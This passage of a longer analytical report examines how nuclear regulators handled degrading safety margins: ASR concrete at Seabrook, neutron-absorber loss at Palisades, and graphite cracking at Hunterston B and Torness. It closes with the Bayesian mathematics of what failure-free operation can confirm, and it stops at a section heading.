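The NRC staff had already attached two conditions, (a) and (b), because NextEra's approach was the first of its kind. These required NextEra to check periodically that the plant's concrete was expanding similarly to the specimens, and to retest the stiffness formula in 2025 and 2035. The board added four more, (c) through (f).

**Condition (c)** concerns the control extensometers, which NextEra had installed at selected places where surface cracking was still below 1.0 mm/m. They can show whether a wall is growing thicker while its surface looks sound, as Saouma feared. NextEra had planned to check this in 2025 and every ten years after that, but the board required a check every six months. The fastest growth that any extensometer at Seabrook had recorded was 0.2 mm/m a year. At that rate, a wall would grow by 2 mm/m in ten years but 0.1 mm/m in six months. This is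 the most useful of the four conditions because it directly tests the disputed assumption and the instruments were already in place.

**Condition (d)** concerns the steel bars, which swelling concrete stretches. If calculations show that swelling and other loads will stress a bar beyond its yield strength, the point at which it stretches permanently, NextEra must set up monitoring to prevent or detect this. The strain at that point is the yield strength divided by the stiffness of the steel, both in thousands of pounds per square inch:

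60 ÷ 29,000 = 0.0021, or about 2.1 mm/m

The NRC staff considered NextEra's existing check at 2.0 mm/m conservative. But the gap of only about 3 per cent leaves little room for measurement error or the extra strain of an earthquake. Condition (d) helps because it counts all the loads together. However, it takes effect only when a calculation predicts trouble, so it cannot show whether the calculation is too optimistic.

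If any area's growth through the wall "significantly exceeds" 0.2 mm/m a year, condition (e) requires NextEra to evaluate whether measuring every six months is still often enough.

Condition (f) requires NextEra to have every core it extracts examined under a microscope for internal cracks and delamination (splitting into layers). The board had found that NextEra lacked an adequate way to screen for either. The condition sets no minimum number of cores, so it produces evidence only when NextEra drills for some other reason.

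### Attempts to tighten the terms

Ten days after the decision, C-10 asked the board to reopen the record and tighten all four conditions. It wanted error bars on the measurements under (c), acoustic sensors to detect breaking bars under (d), the word "significantly" removed from (e), and microscopy under (f) that could detect cracks as small as 10 micrometres. The NRC staff agreed that "significantly" was too vague, but also proposed raising the threshold to 0.24 mm/m. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2020), issued in November, rejected C-10's requests and the staff's new threshold, so NextEra still has to judge for itself what counts as a significant excess.

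C-10 now had the burden of proof. To reopen a closed record, it had to show that its request was timely, raised a significant safety issue and would probably have changed the result. C-10 said that it could not have commented on conditions the board had not yet written. The judges replied that the commissioners had mentioned in 2019 that the board could add conditions, so C-10 could have proposed its own at the hearing.

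That reply was least convincing on the acoustic sensors. Saouma had proposed them at the hearing, where the board ruled them outside the scope of the case. The board later made monitoring of the bars a possible requirement, then rejected the sensor proposal as a repeated argument that came too late. The microscopy request was weaker. The staff pointed out that delamination cracks are much wider than 10 micrometres and that standard methods can find them.

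In October 2022, C-10 petitioned the NRC to order NextEra to comply with the amendment faster, citing violations that inspectors had reported since 2021. The NRC turned the petition down in March 2023, in a letter forwarded by Kim (2023) in *Petition Review Board review of 2.206 petition submitted October 4, 2022*, saying that it had already reviewed the issues and was following them up through routine inspections. It added that a petition generally needs to contain actionable information the NRC does not already have. This requirement is hard to meet for a group that relies largely on the NRC's own inspection reports, and it is similar to what the Inspector General criticized over Davis-Besse, where the agency wanted proof of danger. NextEra still had to satisfy inspectors that each damaged structure could do its job.

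The NRC also explained that NextEra measures each structure periodically and compares the results with thresholds, rather than trying to predict the condition of the concrete up to the end of the licence in 2050. This approach still needs a short forecast, because the concrete keeps swelling between measurements. In 2021, inspectors had found that NextEra's evaluations of several structures showed they were sound at the time but did not allow for further swelling before the next inspection. The NRC rated the finding as having very low safety significance.

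### What the measurements have shown

Measured expansion was still within the tested range in September 2024, when NRC staff briefed the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the expansion varied between structures but was said to be well below the levels reached in the Texas tests.

Even so, six of the 28 affected structures did not meet the requirements of the plant's licence. If swelling stays within the tested range, the tests support the assumed strength of a wall, but swelling also adds load. NextEra planned to strengthen two of the six and expected to bring the other four back into compliance mainly through further analysis.

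One of those four is a cooling tower whose measurements were nearing their thresholds in 2022. NextEra has limited access to monitor the parts that are under water, so it assumes a pessimistic amount of expansion there. This assumption raises the calculated load, and more measurements could lower that load enough for the tower to comply.

Tests on separate specimens could not have revealed some of the damage. The building around the reactor's containment deformed until it touched a neighbouring pumphouse, closing a gap that the designers had left for earthquakes. During a refuelling shutdown in 2021, inspectors also learned of cracked and flaking concrete in the pit around the reactor, which is normally too radioactive to enter while the plant is running. NextEra calculated that the structure could still withstand the effects of ASR, and NRC staff reviewed its full evaluation on site in March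 2024.

The favourable report on expansion came before NextEra's first new test of the stiffness formula, due in 2025. The advisory committee had asked for another briefing within about six to nine months. The latest inspection report in the NRC's chronology of the case dates from February 2025, and the agency plans to keep inspecting the concrete for as long as the plant operates.

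## Fuel-pool absorbers and graphite cores: margins lost unwatched and watched

NextEra measures how far the concrete at Seabrook has swollen, so it can tell whether the walls are still within the tested range. The operator of Palisades, a reactor in Michigan, relied on neutron-absorbing panels in its fuel pool for at least 20 years without measuring them. In 2008 it found that several had lost about two thirds of their absorber. EDF's British arm regularly inspected the graphite in the two reactors at Hunterston B in Scotland. In 2018 it found more cracked bricks than its safety case allowed for, and it kept one reactor shut until the British regulator, ONR, accepted a new case with a higher limit.

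### How the panels prevent a chain reaction

Fuel that has left a reactor can still sustain a chain reaction if enough of it stands close together in water. The water slows the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting atoms, and each split releases more neutrons. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before:

neutrons after *n* generations = neutrons at the start × *k*ⁿ

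If *k* is 0.95, about half the neutrons are left after 14 generations and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1, the reaction keeps going, and if it is 1.05, the number of neutrons roughly doubles in 14 generations.

US rules usually require *k* to be no higher than 0.95 even if racks holding the most reactive fuel are flooded with plain water, as NRC's *Information Notice 2009-26* (2009) explains. Some pools also contain dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons. An operator that counts this boron towards safety must show that *k* is no higher than 0.95 with the boron and below 1 without it.

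Spacing the fuel out also keeps *k* low, but it takes up room. As their pools filled, operators installed racks with absorbing panels to store more fuel, according to EPRI Journal's *Years of EPRI Research Equip Nuclear Plant Operators*. The panels contain boron-10, the form of boron that absorbs neutrons. The bound is the amount of boron-10 per square centimetre that the operator's safety analysis assumes. In the NRC's terms, an operator "credits" the panels if it needs them to keep *k* within the limit.

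A panel's protection is not proportional to its boron content. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new panel lets through 1 in 1,000 slow neutrons, and that each third of its boron cuts the number getting through by a factor of ten. A panel with one third of its boron left then lets through 1 in 10. It still stops 90 per cent of the neutrons, but lets through a hundred times as many as a new panel.

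### Swollen racks at Palisades

The panels at Palisades were made of Carborundum, a mixture of boron carbide powder and resin. According to NRC (2013), this material was tested for its ability to perform in a fuel pool before it was installed.

In 1988, staff had trouble lowering a fuel assembly into one of the racks because a wall had swollen. By 2009 they knew of 14 swollen cells, 11 of which held fuel, and had found most of them when they could not remove an assembly. After another assembly stuck in 2007, the operator investigated and suspected the panels. On 15 July 2008 it tested about 2 per cent of the storage positions with a neutron source and a detector. The lowest reading corresponded to about a third of the original boron-10.

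The racks no longer met the 0.95 limit for plain water. Nobody could say when the loss began or how fast it progressed, because the operator had never monitored how well the panels absorbed neutrons. The NRC thought the loss might have started as early as 1988, so the assumption in the safety analysis could have been wrong for up to 20 years.

NRC guidance from 1978 said that operators' checks on such materials "should include actual tests", but Wong (2010), an NRC engineer, writes that the guidance "suggested" these tests. Operators formally bore the burden of proof, since they had to keep *k* within the limit, but this had little effect while nobody asked to see a measurement.

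The operator had already tested Boraflex, a different absorber in the same pool. In August 1993 staff removed samples and found that as much as 90 per cent of the Boraflex in them had gone. NRC (1996) reported that tests on the racks themselves showed no similar loss, because the panels there sat in relatively watertight enclosures. By 1996 the plant had tested its Boraflex racks but not its Carborundum racks, even though the Carborundum racks had begun to swell eight years earlier.

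The NRC resolved the problem by approving a licence amendment under which the operator stopped claiming credit for the Carborundum and had to restrict how it arranged fuel in the pool. This was better than assuming a third of the boron, because the operator had tested only one position in 50 and other panels could have been worse. A pool-wide average would not have helped either, because safety depends on the worst small group of panels. The NRC notes that as few as four assemblies may be enough for a chain reaction.

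An operator that takes no credit for the panels assumes they contain no boron. The real amount cannot be lower, so nobody has to measure it. The safety case then depends more on factors such as the arrangement of the fuel and any boron in the water, which staff can check with loading records and water samples. The panels' shape can still matter, because a swollen panel may fill with gas and displace water that the analysis assumes is there.

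### What the NRC asked every plant

Other plants had trouble with their panels too. NRC's *Generic Letter 2016-01* (2016) describes several cases:

- At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the operator calculated in 2010 that its Boraflex panels would leave enough margin until 2014. NRC reviewers found that it had misjudged how fast they were degrading, and a new calculation showed that several were already below the required level.
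- At Beaver Valley, also in Pennsylvania, samples of an absorber called Boral had a few small blisters in 2002 and numerous blisters in 2007.
- At Seabrook, Boral samples had also blistered by 2003, but they still contained all their boron. The operator began monitoring and added an allowance for blisters to its analysis.

The NRC concluded that there was a gap in its own knowledge. In 2010 it had acknowledged, in guidance on licence renewal, that existing guidance generally did not deal adequately with the ageing of absorbers other than Boraflex. It issued the generic letter in April 2016, almost eight years after the tests at Palisades. All operating power reactors with the older type of licence had to reply in writing and under oath, and the NRC requested the replies within 210 days. It wanted to know:

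- what the panels were made of, how they were installed and what condition they were in
- how the operator monitored them, how often and how accurately
- why the interval between checks was short enough
- how the safety analysis represented the panels, and how monitoring ensured that their real condition was no worse
- why they would still work during an event such as an earthquake.

The item on the safety analysis is effectively a request for confirmatory monitoring. How much detail an operator had to give depended on its category.

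| Category | Operator's position | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims no credit for panels | A letter confirming this |
| 2 | Has NRC approval to stop claiming credit, and will do so within 24 months | A letter promising this, plus details of any other absorber it still credits |
| 3 | Has a monitoring programme written into its licence or technical specifications | A letter citing the programme and any changes to it |
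| 4 | All other operators | Details on up to five topics, depending on the material |

This arrangement gave operators an incentive to give up the credit or make monitoring a binding duty, since either would let them avoid the detailed questions. A monitoring programme that the NRC had approved but not written into the licence was not enough for category 3, presumably because the operator could change it more easily.

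For category 4, the NRC asked about all five topics if the panels were Carborundum, Boraflex or a similar material called Tetrabor. It asked about three for Boral and two for borated steel and the newer metal mixtures. Asking most about materials that have already failed is sensible, but Carborundum had also passed its early tests, so a good record is weak evidence about a material that few people have examined after decades in a pool.

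The letter also did not require any new analyses or monitoring programmes. Operators had to provide only information that they could find with a reasonable search of their records. The NRC estimated that most would need no more than 170 hours per reactor. An operator that had never measured its panels therefore had to disclose this, but did not have to measure them. The NRC left any such requirement for later, when it would have to follow its rules on imposing new duties on existing plants.

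Monitoring is also harder to start late. Most plants keep small samples of the absorber, called coupons, in the pool and test them periodically. An operator who runs out cannot add more, because coupons must enter the pool with the panels to age in the same way. The alternative is to measure the panels directly, as Palisades did.

The Electric Power Research Institute has developed a programme that lets plants without coupons use data from other pools. An engineer at Exelon, which ran 22 reactors, told EPRI Journal that this was reasonable "because all spent fuel pools are similar", and that it could save money and reduce workers' radiation dose. The NRC accepted a draft version of the programme. But Boraflex coupons and panels in the same pool at Palisades had aged very differently, which is a reason for caution. The coupons had aged worse than the panels, which is the safer direction for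 an error, but the reverse could happen elsewhere.

### Why graphite bricks crack

Hunterston B had two advanced gas-cooled reactors, a British type in which a core of graphite bricks slows the neutrons and carbon dioxide gas carries the heat away. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) describes a core of about 3,000 fuel bricks, each 825 mm high and 460 mm across. The bricks form vertical channels for the fuel, and keys in slots on their outer surfaces hold them in line.

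Neutrons make the graphite shrink unevenly within each brick. Together with temperature differences, this builds up stress, which concentrates at the slots. Late in the reactor's life, bricks begin to split there from top to bottom. Engineers call this keyway root cracking and had long expected it.

A brick with a single crack open by no more than 6 mm behaves much as if it were intact. But a brick with a wider crack, or one that has split into several pieces, gives its neighbours room to move. If enough bricks moved, the control rod channels could bend and the rods might not go in fully. The danger is greatest in an earthquake, which would shake the loosened core just when operators needed to shut down the reactor. Loose pieces of graphite could also jam moving fuel or obstruct the gas that cools it.

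EDF therefore had to show that all 81 control rods would go in, even in a once-in-10,000-years earthquake. Twelve of the rods had extra joints so they could enter a distorted channel. These twelve could shut the reactor down by themselves, and a nitrogen system could keep it shut down. EDF treated both as backups and did not rely on them in its main argument.

### Hunterston B from 2018 to closure

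In its pre-2018 safety case for Reactor 3, EDF showed by analysis that the core could tolerate 700 cracked bricks, and it planned to stay below an "operational allowance" of 350. The limits were lower for the more harmful kinds of crack, such as 20 bricks with a single crack open by more than 18 mm.

An inspection in March 2018 showed that Reactor 3 had exceeded 350. ONR (2019) later put the estimate at 377, based on inspections of 86 of the reactor's 308 fuel channels. EDF said in its *Hunterston B Update* (2018) that cracks were appearing slightly faster than its model had predicted. The company believed the reactor could return to service but decided to keep it shut while it revised the safety case.

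The forecast was wrong because EDF had left out what it calls induced cracking, in which a cracked brick can push against its neighbour as the crack opens and crack that brick too. The NRC had similarly left corrosion out of its calculation for Davis-Besse. At Hunterston, however, an inspection revealed the mistake while the estimated number of cracked bricks was still 323 below the level EDF had shown to be tolerable.

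ONR then allowed the two reactors to run for only a few months at a time. It set the limits in terawatt-days (TWd) of total energy produced since each reactor first started.

| ONR's decision | Reactor | Limit (TWd) | Approximate running time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 4 | 16.025 | 4 months |
| August 2020 | 3 | 16.425 | 6 months |
| September 2020 | 4 | 16.25 | 6 months |
| April 2021 | 3 | 16.7 | 6 months |
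| April 2021 | 4 | 16.52 | 6 months |

Energy is a better measure than a date for this kind of ageing, because neutrons damage the graphite only while the reactor is running. A long shutdown does not use up any of the limit, so a delay gives the operator no reason to ask for an extension.

Reactor 4 had fewer cracked bricks, an estimated 209. In August 2019 ONR let it run until its core was expected to be in roughly the same condition as Reactor 3's in March 2018, so ONR's inspectors already had some idea of what to expect. Inspections after that run, and after similar runs at Hinkley Point B in Somerset, found cracking within the predicted range.

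Reactor 3 stayed shut for about two and a half years. For its return, EDF raised the tolerable level from 700 to 1,331 cracked bricks and dropped the operational allowance. Instead, it predicted, with 99.9 per cent confidence, the maximum number of bricks that would have cracked after six months. ONR would then require another inspection and a new safety case. The table gives the main figures.

| Type of cracked brick | Forecast after 6 months | Forecast after 12 months | Level shown to be tolerable |
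|---|---|---|---|
| All | 781 | 943 | 1,331 |
| One crack, open 6 to 12 mm | 109 | 224 | 831 |
| One crack, open more than 12 mm | 22 | 28 | 200 |
| Two or more cracks | 49 | 68 | 300 |

The three more harmful types add up to 180 bricks after six months, less than a quarter of the total. Most of the others would have a single narrow crack. But the 99.9 per cent covers only the uncertainty that EDF had built into its model, so it could not cover another missing mechanism like the one in 2018.

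ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7799* (2021) describes the final safety case that ONR accepted for both reactors in April 2021. The tolerable level was now 1,900 cracked bricks, nearly two thirds of the core. EDF predicted 947 for Reactor 3 and 929 for Reactor 4 after six more months. ONR made the restart conditional on satisfactory inspections. EDF had already announced that it would start removing the fuel by 7 January 2022.

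Reactor 3 stopped generating in November 2021 and Reactor 4 in January 2022. ONR (2025) describes the closure as EDF's commercial decision. ONR therefore never had to refuse another increase, although its graphite inspector had warned in 2020 that EDF's method was "approaching its limit of viability".

### Did raising the limit erode the margin?

A critic could say that a limit is not really a limit if it is raised after an operator exceeds it. EDF had planned for no more than 350 cracked bricks in Reactor 3, and three years later ONR accepted a forecast of 947. ONR's report describes EDF's strategy as justifying higher levels of damage as the core aged. The French regulator could be criticised on similar grounds for moving its deadline at Flamanville 3.

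EDF's best reply is that 350 was never close to the point of danger. It was half of a level that EDF had already shown to be tolerable, and ONR calls it "arbitrary". Even 700 was only as far as EDF had taken its analysis at the time. Nobody had calculated that the control rods would jam at 701. The distance between the planned or predicted number and the tolerable level also stayed roughly in proportion:

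| Safety case for Reactor 3 | Planned or predicted | Tolerable level | Share of tolerable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2018 | 350 | 700 | 50% |
| August 2020 | 781 | 1,331 | 59% |
| April 2021 | 947 | 1,900 | 50% |

This reply is convincing for the 2018 inspection. The allowance worked as an early warning, and EDF kept the reactor shut even though it thought the reactor could run.

It is less convincing for what followed, because EDF gave up some margin that the table does not show. In earlier safety cases, EDF had demonstrated that the core could cope with somewhat more damage than the tolerable level. In 2020 it did not, and ONR's inspector wrote that 1,331 "appears to be a limit of tolerance", though one based on cautious assumptions. EDF had not worked out how much margin those assumptions provided, so nobody could quantify what remained.

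EDF also found that parts of its earlier analysis were too optimistic. It had not properly allowed for how the building would rock in an earthquake, and some of the keys between bricks could be up to 45 per cent weaker than it had assumed. To account for these errors, EDF estimated that an earthquake might badly crack another 100 bricks. Added to the 49 in the forecast, that made about 150, compared with a tolerable level of 300. ONR accepted this, but only after asking for considerably more evidence than EDF had first submitted. The original limit was therefore probably well below the point of danger, but EDF knew less about how far below than it implied in its reply.

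The later increase to 1,900 came from a revised earthquake assumption, a more realistic model of badly cracked bricks and the inclusion of friction between bricks. But EDF lowered the limit for single cracks open by 6 to 12 mm from 831 to 620. ONR's inspector was satisfied that the core would remain within the limits even if EDF's most pessimistic forecasts were right and the core aged twice as fast as expected.

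Inspections could show whether the number of cracked bricks matched the forecast, and after 2018 it did, but they could not show whether the control rods would enter a core with 1,900 cracked bricks during a severe earthquake. The tolerable level of cracking rose by a factor of 2.7 mainly because of calculations, while monitoring confirmed only the forecast number of cracked bricks.

Raising the limit did use up margin, but both EDF and ONR knew it. EDF had to justify each increase before the reactor could run, and each permission expired after a few months. At Palisades, nobody had decided to give up the margin that was lost.

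### The stations still running

EDF still operates advanced gas-cooled reactors at four stations. Heysham 1 and Hartlepool are due to close in March 2028, and Heysham 2 and Torness in March 2030 (Power Technology, 2025). ONR rated EDF's inspection of the graphite in Heysham 1's Reactor 2 "Green" for compliance (*Heysham 1 inspection ID 54169*, 2026).

Torness, east of Edinburgh, is the more difficult case. ONR accepted a new safety case for Torness and Heysham 2 in April 2024. The most heavily used reactors were approaching the energy limit in the old safety case, and this time EDF raised the limit before they reached it. According to The Ferret, a Scottish investigative news site, ONR found shortfalls in EDF's crack predictions and questioned its ability to predict the future state of the core. ONR nevertheless considered the risks tolerable.

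The estimated number of cracked bricks in Torness Reactor 1 then rose from 585 in March 2025 to 782 in August, an increase of about a third. Reactor 2 had its first crack in May 2025 and an estimated 62 cracked bricks by February 2026. ONR gave the August and February figures to The Ferret, which published them in *Alarm over bid to keep cracked reactors running*. These whole-core estimates are based on small samples. In March 2025, EDF inspected 16 channels in Reactor 1, containing 128 bricks. Operations Engineer's *Inspection shutdowns in UK AGR nuclear power plants* quotes ONR as acknowledging that it may not be practicable to inspect a statistically significant sample of an entire core.

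The article contrasts Torness with Hunterston B, which it says closed after an estimated 586 cracks were found in its two reactors. The comparison makes Torness look worse than it should, because 586 is the sum of the 377 and 209 that ONR reported in 2019, and both Hunterston reactors ran for many months after that.

The forecasts are a better reason for concern, because ONR's graphite experts saw "a continuation of the trend of under-predicting cracking" after an inspection in September 2025. ONR raised this formally with EDF. It also lacked confidence in EDF's crack-width measurements, and EDF admitted errors and corrected them. Meanwhile, EDF was asking for a higher tolerable level of damage, and the two had not agreed after several meetings in 2025.

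In December 2025, inspectors also examined how staff at Torness use the load on the fuel-handling machine to detect loose graphite before it can cause a jam, according to ONR's *Torness* (2026). The Ferret reported that EDF had proposed raising the permitted number of such snags from one to five.

ONR maintains that the current number of cracked bricks does not challenge the margins in the safety case. EDF says it is highly confident that it can shut the reactors down in all circumstances. Outsiders cannot check either statement, because ONR has withheld the technical details of the Torness case under export-control rules, although it published the equivalent figures for Hunterston B.

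ONR has good reason to resist a higher limit until EDF's forecasts improve. If the forecasts are too low, the real margin is already smaller than it looks, and raising the limit would let EDF run the reactor further into a range where its forecasts have been wrong.

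## What failure-free operation can confirm, in numbers

The fuel pool at Palisades operated for years under a wrong assumption without an accident. Operators and regulators often find such a record reassuring, with some reason, because a system that fails often is unlikely to run for long without failing. How much it should reassure them depends on the length of the record, how sure they were to begin with, and whether they would have noticed a failure. Researchers at the Centre for Software Reliability at City, University of London, have worked out the mathematics, mainly for software in reactors, aircraft and self-driving cars.

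### The claim and the doubt about it

Suppose a safety case claims that a system fails with a probability of at most *q*₁ each time it operates. This figure is a bound, and the argument for it may contain a mistake. If *x* is the probability that the claim is wrong, and *q*₂ is the failure probability in that case, then:

expected risk = (1 − *x*) × *q*₁ + *x* × *q*₂

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, applies this to newly certified airliners. He supposes that 90 per cent of new models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, but that the other 10 per cent have one on every hundredth flight. A passenger who does not know which kind of model she is boarding accepts a risk of:

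0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

That is one in 1,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. The percentages are illustrative, but the conclusion does not depend on them. Almost all of the risk comes from the second term, so the manufacturer would gain practically nothing by proving one in a billion instead of one in ten million, while halving the doubt would halve the risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI between the probability in a claim and confidence in the argument for it.

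Doubt of this kind affected the licensing of Sizewell B, a British reactor, in the early 1990s. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that experts could not agree that the evidence for the reactor's protection software supported a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands. The regulators accepted one in 1,000 instead, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second layer of protection. Statistical tests supported the weaker claim only after the reactor was licensed.

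Nobody had said how confident the regulators were, or needed to be. If a wrong claim could mean certain failure (*q*₂ = 1), an assessor would have to be 99.91 per cent sure that the probability of failure was no higher than one in 10,000 before treating one in 1,000 as a safe value. Bishop and colleagues concede that this is too strict to be useful before the system has operated.

### How a clean record reduces the doubt

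A bad system is less likely than a good one to complete *n* operations without failing. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the doubt after *n* clean operations is:

new doubt = *x*(1 − *q*₂)ⁿ ÷ [(1 − *x*)(1 − *q*₁)ⁿ + *x*(1 − *q*₂)ⁿ]

In Strigini's example, a bad airliner has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 flights safely (0.99 to the power 100), while a good one is almost certain to. After 100 safe flights, the probability that the airliner is bad therefore falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 × 0.37 ÷ (0.9 + 0.037), or about 4 per cent. The risk on the next flight is then about 4 per cent of one in a hundred, or 390 in a million. After 1,000 safe flights, it is 0.15 in a million, close to the original claim.

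This result is too optimistic because it assumes that a bad airliner crashes on one flight in a hundred. An airliner that crashes on one flight in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 flights. If *q*₂ is set to one in 1,000, the initial risk is ten times lower, but the risk after 1,000 flights is 39 in a million, more than 250 times higher than with one in a hundred. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) explain in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that a high fixed *q*₂ stops being conservative because safe operation soon makes it unbelievable.

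The City researchers avoid this by choosing, for each *n*, whichever *q*₂ gives the highest remaining risk. They call the general approach conservative Bayesian inference: the assessor states only what she can defend, and the mathematics fills in the rest as unfavourably as possible. When *q*₁ is very small, the risk from a wrong claim is roughly:

*x* ÷ (1 − *x*) × *q*₂(1 − *q*₂)ⁿ

A high *q*₂ would probably have caused a failure already, and a very low one adds little risk. The product is largest when *q*₂ is about 1/*n*, where it comes to about 1/(*e* × *n*), with *e* ≈ 2.718. This gives a short form of the 2011 result:

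worst-case risk ≈ *x* ÷ [(1 − *x*) × *e* × *n*]

With *x* = 0.1 and *n* = 1,000, it gives 0.1 ÷ (0.9 × 2.718 × 1,000), or about 4 in 100,000. The paper's exact figure is 3.9 in 100,000. The table applies both methods to the airliner.

| Clean flights | Risk per million flights, *q*₂ fixed at 1 in 100 | Risk per million flights, worst *q*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 390 | 390 |
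| 1,000 | 0.15 | 39 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 4 |

In the worst case, reducing the risk tenfold takes ten times as much failure-free operation. The airliner would need about 390,000 failure-free flights before its worst-case risk fell to two in ten million, twice the claimed risk.

An airline with many aircraft can fly that many flights, but a single nuclear plant cannot operate for long enough. With the same 10 per cent doubt, 30 years without an accident bring the worst-case risk of one down to about 1.3 in 1,000 a year. Reaching 5 in 100,000 would take nearly 800 years.

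### When only some failures come to light

These results assume that somebody notices every failure. The City papers state this condition, and the following arithmetic, which is not theirs, relaxes it.

Suppose that people notice only a share *d* of failures. The chance that a bad system completes *n* operations without a noticed failure is then (1 − *d* × *q*₂)ⁿ, which for small *q*₂ is about the same as (1 − *q*₂) to the power *d* × *n*. The record is therefore worth only *d* × *n* operations:

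worst-case risk ≈ *x* ÷ [(1 − *x*) × *e* × *d* × *n*]

| Share of failures noticed | Worst-case risk per million flights after 1,000 apparently clean flights |
|---|---|
| All | 39 |
| 1 in 10 | 390 |
| 1 in 100 | 3,900 |
| None | 100,000 |

The short formula breaks down when *d* is zero, but the full one still works. Good and bad systems then both show no recorded failures, so the doubt stays at 10 per cent however long the system runs. For an operator who notices one failure in ten, noticing every failure would help as much as running the system ten times longer.

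Many failures are harder to notice than an airliner crash. A broken protection system shows no sign of failure until someone tests or needs it, and damage can stay hidden for years, as the corrosion did at Davis-Besse. Strigini therefore wants "surprise-free operation under strict monitoring", which means counting near misses as well as accidents. This can expose a wrong claim before anyone gets hurt.

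The records also need enough detail to distinguish different kinds of error. The software that monitors a self-driving car can brake when there is no danger or fail to brake when there is, and a log that only counts errors mixes the two. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even a cautious analysis of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Some errors are also hard to identify. If the car brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to work out what would have happened without braking. The paper does not model the uncertainty in those judgements, so the problem could be worse than its results suggest.

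### What has to stay the same

The formulas treat each operation as another draw with the same chance of failure. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, point out that this assumption is certain to hold only if neither the system nor its use changes. Past and future operations must also be comparable. Safe driving in summer is poor evidence of safety on winter roads, and a single test car cannot sample all the regions where a fleet will later drive.

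Failures on different occasions should also be independent. A thousand flights on one route in calm weather are more like one long test than a thousand separate ones. An assessor who doubts that failures are independent can include that doubt in the calculation, as Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*.

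Ageing is a bigger problem because an ageing part, like the corroding hanger in the opening example, is weaker now than it was during most of its failure-free operation. Engineers have long used models in which the failure rate changes with age, but these require evidence of how fast the part is declining, and a record without failures provides little. Confirmatory monitoring of an ageing part therefore has to measure the margin itself.

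A change of version also interrupts the failure-free record, because the system that could now fail is not the one that produced the evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires that testing used to support a reliability claim be done on the same version of the software. An improved version may well be safer, but repairs can introduce new faults.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how many miles without a death a developer would need to show with 95 per cent confidence that its self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than American drivers, about one in 92 million miles. A standard statistical test needs 275 million miles. If earlier evidence has already made the developer 90 per cent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than American drivers, their method needs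 only 69 million.

The developer then replaces version A, which has driven those 69 million miles, with version B:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles B must drive without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of 1 per cent about the update thus adds 19 million miles to the requirement. In the last row, B needs more miles than A did, although the developer thinks B is probably at least as safe. This is because the developer had strong grounds for confidence in A before the first mile, whereas its confidence in B rests only on the comparison with A. The same problem affects AI models, which developers frequently replace.

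Moving the same system to a new setting has a similar effect. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle has completed 200 clean runs in its new environment. Adding 1,000 clean runs from the old environment raises confidence in its safety only from 84 to about 90 per cent, and further runs from the old environment would add little.

### Permission in stages

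A short record cannot confirm a very low failure probability, but it can support a limited period of further operation. Bishop and colleagues showed in 2022 that if an assessor starts out 92 per cent sure that a simple system has no dangerous design fault, then after any period without a mishap she can be 95 per cent confident that the system will run for another five times as long without one.

The calendar time covered by five times as much operation depends on how the fleet grows. For a fleet of constant size, one failure-free year supports five more years. If vehicles join the fleet at a steady rate from the start, it supports only about 17 months, because the larger fleet uses up the allowance sooner. A regulator who grants permission in years should therefore also limit the size of the fleet, much as ONR limited energy output at Hunterston B.

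The Hunterston permissions also depended on inspections, which this method leaves out. The method would be unsuitable for a graphite core, because each period of operation makes the next one more dangerous. A single mishap also removes all of the confidence, since it proves that the system has faults.

### Is the worst case too severe?

An engineer could object that nobody believes in a *q*₂ that keeps moving to the most damaging value. The method also assumes the worst when the original claim is right. If the assessor says only that the failure probability is probably below *q*₁, the calculation then sets it to exactly *q*₁. Even a billion failure-free operations could therefore never support a figure below *q*₁, a result that Bishop and colleagues (2022) themselves call neither useful nor credible.

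They respond by letting the assessor claim more, provided she has evidence for it. In the 2011 paper, an expert is 90 per cent sure that a system fails on no more than 500 demands in a million. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case figure is 539 in a million. If the expert is instead 90 per cent sure that the system has no faults at all, the figure is 39 in a million. Such confidence is plausible for a very simple device with a formal proof of correctness, but hardly for a large program.

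An assessor can also add a backup claim. Suppose the airliner's manufacturer can show that the accident probability is no higher than one in 10,000 even if the main argument is wrong. The initial risk then falls from one in ten to about one in 100,000. The backup stops helping after roughly 10,000 accident-free flights, when those flights alone have ruled out most values above one in 10,000. Strigini thinks regulators are right to like seeing backup claims, even though they would be superfluous if the main claim were certain.

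The severity is also partly deliberate. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a thesis from City, suggests that very conservative results can serve as a warning when someone makes a claim on less rigorous grounds. Some claims have been badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues (2022) cite the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was certain to destroy it, and early Space Shuttle software with a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

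### Where the doubt comes from

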